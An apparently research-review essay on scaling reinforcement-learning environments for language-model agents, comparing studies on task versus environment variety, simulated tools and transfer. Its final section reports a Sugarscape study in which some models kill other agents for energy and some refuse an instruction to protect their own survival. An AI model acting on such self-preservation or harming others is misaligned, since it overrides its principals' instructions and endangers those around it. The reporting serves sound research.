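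Next, the agent writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks the solution. The solution can reach the data only through the tools, which guarantees that the tools are enough to solve the task. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises the solution or the checker. It then makes the task harder step by step and adds tools when the existing ones are no longer enough.

In one of the resulting tasks, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total, with ratings of at least 4.0 each, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser if the hotel is cheaper. An agent may have to search through many combinations to find a valid plan, but a program can check a plan almost instantly.

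To leave out tasks too hard to learn from, DeepSeek kept only those its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks. The remaining tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, the best commercial model DeepSeek tested succeeded 62% of the time on a single attempt.

Wang and colleagues used this method to generate 1,000 environments at a cost of about 57 cents each. They started from a list of 100 popular websites and covered subjects such as shopping, finance and travel. Each environment had, on average, about 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code. An earlier project, *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), also wrote tools as code that acts on databases. It trained models first in general tool use and then in particular fields, but left reinforcement learning to future work.

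When Wang and colleagues asked two language models to inspect 100 of their cheaply made environments, one found bugs in 74 and the other in 83, although the bugs made only 11% to 14% of the tasks impossible. Automatic checks of the agent's work can also be wrong. The team got better results when a language model made the final judgement, using both the checking program's output and a record of the agent's actions, than when either the program or the language model judged alone.

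*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes more elaborate precautions. One agent sets up the environment and deletes anything that would give away the answer. Several others attempt the task, and another reviews their attempts for factual errors and opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek also collects failures that its employees report and recreates the circumstances as new environments, so that the model can practise in the situations in which it failed.

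Some teams replace the code with a language model that predicts what each tool would return. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks and tools. On a test of calling software functions, a model trained with real code scored 65.9, while one trained with simulated responses scored 52.5, slightly below its score before training. A simulated database can lose an order that the agent has just placed, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what its actions do.

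*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports better results with a language model trained specifically to simulate environments. Practice in 4,000 simulated environments raised an agent's scores on two tests by 4.3 and 7.1 points. Agents that practised in invented but self-consistent worlds also improved at real search tasks. The gains shrank when the simulator did not receive a detailed starting state. These results suggest that a training world can be fictional as long as its rules stay consistent.

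### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

Developers use "environment scaling" to mean several different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a May 2026 position paper by Zhang, Kong and colleagues, distinguishes three of them.

Trajectory scaling means collecting more attempts at the same kind of task, such as another thousand tries at the trip from Hangzhou. Task scaling adds new goals, limits or starting conditions under the same rules, such as trips from other cities on other budgets. Environment scaling changes the rules. For example, bookings might become final after payment, or a search tool might return only ten hotels at a time.

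All three enlarge an agent's experience, and the last two also enlarge the task pool, but only environment scaling adds new rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent needs this variety to cope with unfamiliar rules, and that no number of extra tasks in one environment can replace it.

They support this with a simple calculation. Let V(E) be an agent's average score on the tasks in environment E, and let E₀ be the one environment in which it trained. Task scaling tries to raise V(E₀), while environment scaling tries to raise the average of V(E) over many environments. They measure the mismatch as

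Δ = average over E of |V(E) − V(E₀)|.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks in its original environment, 90% in a second and 50% in a third. Its average across the two new environments is also 70%, which hides the 20-point difference in each, but Δ is 20 points.

The calculation shows that the best agent for one environment may not be the best across many, but it does not show how much worse that agent will be, so it is not enough to support the argument. Δ can also be large because one environment is harder than another, even if the agent has adapted to both as well as possible. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether extra tasks can replace extra environments, and the position paper supports its argument with none of its own.

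Zhang and colleagues accept that more tasks may be enough when an agent will always work under the same rules. They also warn against counting environments by their code. They consider two environments different only if some course of action would lead the agent to observe something different in each. A thousand online shops with different stock but identical tools might add little more than a thousand tasks in one shop would.

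### Adding environments and testing on new ones

Several teams have trained otherwise similar models on different numbers of environments and tested them on unfamiliar tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning problems such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Wang and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and *EnvFactory* (2026) used environments with tools.

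| Study | Training environments | Test | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1, 4, 16 or 256 | 50 unseen kinds of problem | Larger sets gave better scores for all four models | Nothing (identical training set-up) |
| Wang and colleagues | 10, 100 or 526 | Three sets of tool-use tasks | Large losses with 10, gains with 100, further gains with 526 | Number of distinct tasks |
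| *EnvFactory* | 50, 75 or 85 | Unseen tool-use tasks | Larger sets gave better scores for all three models | Probably the number of distinct tasks |
| Dong and colleagues | 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 1,978 | Four groups of tool-use tasks | Average rose from 18.4% to 38.5% | Distinct tasks, and whether the model had any of this training |

Zeng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of variety. Each of their environments can generate an unlimited number of problems, so a model trained on only one environment never ran out of new problems. It still did worse on unseen kinds of problem than models trained on more environments.

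This supports the general idea of the position paper but does not directly test its claim. In all of these environments, the model reads a problem and writes an answer. It does not have to discover how any tools behave, and its actions do not change a world. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, many of the 256 environments might count as new tasks under the same rules.

The experiments with tools do change the rules, but they also add tasks. Wang and colleagues' training environments had about six tasks each, so 10 environments would have supplied only about 63. If the run with 10 environments was as long as the run with all 526, the model would have trained on each task about a hundred times, compared with about twice in the full run. It may have done badly because it memorised its few tasks, as networks did below the task-diversity thresholds in simpler experiments.

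A cleaner experiment would keep the number of tasks at about 3,300 and spread them over 10, 100 or 500 environments. If agents trained in 10 environments did as well on unfamiliar tools as those trained in 100 or 500, extra tasks could substitute for extra environments.

Dong and colleagues' doubling of the average score combines the benefit of variety with everything the model learned from demonstrations and practice, because the starting score of 18.4% belongs to the underlying model before any of their training. Half of the gain came from web search tasks, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The later steps are more informative because they compare models that had all been trained. Scores rose markedly from 10 to 100 environments and again from 100 to 500, then more slowly up to 1,978.

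*EnvFactory* also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments brought a larger gain than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if every environment were equally useful.

### Variety compared with more training

Zeng and colleagues also compared two ways of continuing to train a small model that had stopped improving. The model had already used more than 20,000 hours of processor time on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and other subjects. Another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 hours on 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points.

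The larger gain took less than a third as much computing, so extra training cannot explain it. But variety may not explain all of it, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model. When the model solved at least 90% of the hardest problems it was currently getting in an environment, the program made that environment harder.

The researchers tested this curriculum separately. A model trained only on easy problems soon mastered them and stopped learning. A model trained on a fixed range that included much harder problems wasted most of its attempts on problems of the wrong difficulty. By step 400 of training on 256 environments, the highest difficulty level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single setting would have suited them all.

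*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that reinforcement learning on the automatically built environments alone substantially improved a model's scores on three sets of tool-use tasks it had never practised. A related model that had practised only programming and web search did not improve on those tasks. The two models may have had different amounts of training, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that practice with real programs and websites does not automatically prepare an agent for other tools.

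### When extra environments do not help

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding environments can make an agent worse. They assembled 200 environments that agents observe through images, then trained agents on increasingly large subsets while keeping total compute fixed. Scores fluctuated as the number of environments increased.

If the training budget is fixed, adding environments means the agent practises less in each. With 200 environments, it gets a fifth as much practice in each as it would with 40. Training on one environment can also change the network's weights in a way that harms performance on another.

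To study this interference, the researchers made two versions of the same environments, one with images and one entirely in text. For each version, they compared a single model trained on the whole mixture with separate models each trained on one environment. Mixing lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 in the text version, but from 48.4 to 43.2 in the image version. The rules and goals were identical, so how an agent perceives its world can affect how much variety it can learn from.

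Zhu and colleagues then chose environments by the abilities they required. They broke agents' behaviour into 72 core abilities, such as identifying the position of a target, and added environments one at a time according to the score

gain = a × new abilities − b × similarity − c × conflict,

where a, b and c set how much each part counts. Similarity measures how closely the new environment resembles one already chosen, and conflict measures how strongly the two pull the weights in opposite directions. Only 30 environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities, and agents trained on those 30 did better than agents trained on all 200. The number of environments was a poor measure of useful variety.

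Training in a single environment can also damage abilities the model already had. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports mostly modest gains, but some large losses, when agents trained in one environment were tested in others. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, one model's score on an online shopping test fell from about 29 to 10.

Liu and colleagues investigated which training environments best prepare models for other environments. They trained each model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. They also rated each environment on how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the tasks require. The amount of information differs from richness, since a long description can repeat a few kinds of object.

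| Training environment | Information at each step | Planning needed | Performance in the other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban (pushing a box through a maze) | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | Medium | High | High |

Realism mattered less than one might expect. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, prepared models for laboratory tasks better than training on ALFWorld, whose household tasks, like laboratory tasks, involve finding and handling objects.

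Four environments are too few to show which property was responsible, so Liu and colleagues tested one property directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent observed. The tasks and rules stayed the same, but agents trained this way did better in other environments. Picking out what matters seems to be a skill that transfers, and a designer can train it without building a larger world.

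### Hazards without predators

A software agent can do permanent harm or face an opponent, even though it has no body to injure. It might delete the only copy of a file, pay the wrong person or send a message it cannot take back. A tool might fail halfway through a purchase and leave the agent unsure whether the payment went through. A user might lie to the agent, or a website might contain instructions meant to take control of it.

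In most of the training environments described here, an agent's mistakes have no lasting consequences. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 isolated copies at a time and could easily reset any of them. An agent that ruined a database lost only the reward for that attempt, so it could experiment freely, as XLand's agents could.

In Wang and colleagues' environments, a badly formatted tool call ended the attempt immediately with a reward of −1, the closest equivalent to death. An agent that merely failed its task received 0. The penalty discouraged careless calls, but it also applied when an agent wrote a refusal instead of calling a tool. One model's score on tests where refusing may be the right response fell from 76.4 to 70.8, and the researchers suspect that the penalty caused the drop. If so, a severe hazard that taught the agent to avoid malformed calls also made it less cautious about tasks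 it may need to refuse.

Irreversible mistakes arise more naturally in Sokoban, where the agent can push a box but cannot pull it, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle becomes impossible. This may have taught Liu and colleagues' models to think before acting, which could be part of why training on Sokoban transferred so well. The experiment cannot show this, because Sokoban also required more planning and supplied more information than ALFWorld. A version in which the agent could pull boxes would help separate these effects.

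Some developers deliberately include failures in training. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, in which agents break working computer systems on purpose to create training material. DeepSeek's rebuilt failures can reproduce the conditions in which an earlier model failed. Both expose agents to failures, but learning to repair a broken system is different from learning to avoid damaging it in the first place.

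None of these experiments varied how often actions were irreversible, tools failed or users were hostile while holding everything else constant. Cheap environments make such a test practical. One group of agents could train with an undo command and another without it, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps. Both groups would then work in unfamiliar environments where deletions are permanent.

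### Attacking and sharing in Sugarscape

Language models can also act in worlds like those used in the evolution experiments. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid.

The grid was 30 by 30 cells. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 by reaching an energy source, and died when it ran out of energy. It could see the 5 by 5 cells around it, send messages, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. It could also use 150 units to reproduce. The instructions described these rules but did not include survival or any other goal.

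The models gathered energy without being asked. Copies of GPT-4o-mini also reproduced when energy was plentiful, and their population grew rapidly over 200 steps. In a larger simulation with room for 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and tried to reproduce often.

In the most extreme test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the map. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately. In a separate test, the researchers told a single agent to collect treasure, and the path to it was either safe or crossed a lethal strip of poison. The table gives the share of trials in which agents behaved in each way.

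| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the treasure instruction, safe path | Followed the treasure instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
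| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The table only weakly supports Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the two Gemini models attacked equally often under the ordinary instructions. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the ordinary instructions and in one of six when told it was a game. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

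The models cannot have learned any of this behaviour from the simulated danger, because their weights never changed and each agent's memory went back only three steps. Selection could not have produced it either. Every agent in a run used the same model, so a killer's descendants would have been no more aggressive than its victim's. In the worlds of Bejjani and colleagues, by contrast, a tendency to attack could spread because successful attackers had more children.

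The models must have had these tendencies before the experiment. Masumori and Ikegami attribute them to human text, which is full of reasoning about food, danger and competition. Their explanation is plausible, and it supports the reply that text carries lessons from the dangerous world people live in. But every model in the study had learned from text containing those lessons, so the experiment does not isolate their effect. Companies also train their models further after the initial training on text, which may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in the same situation where GPT-4o killed. The instructions also played a part, since they told the agents that they could die and could kill others for energy.

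Even in simple foraging, the models' success depended on how the researchers described the world. The models collected two to three times as much energy when given the coordinates of nearby objects as when given a map drawn in text characters. The food and the rules were the same in both cases, so knowing that food matters was not enough for a model to find it.
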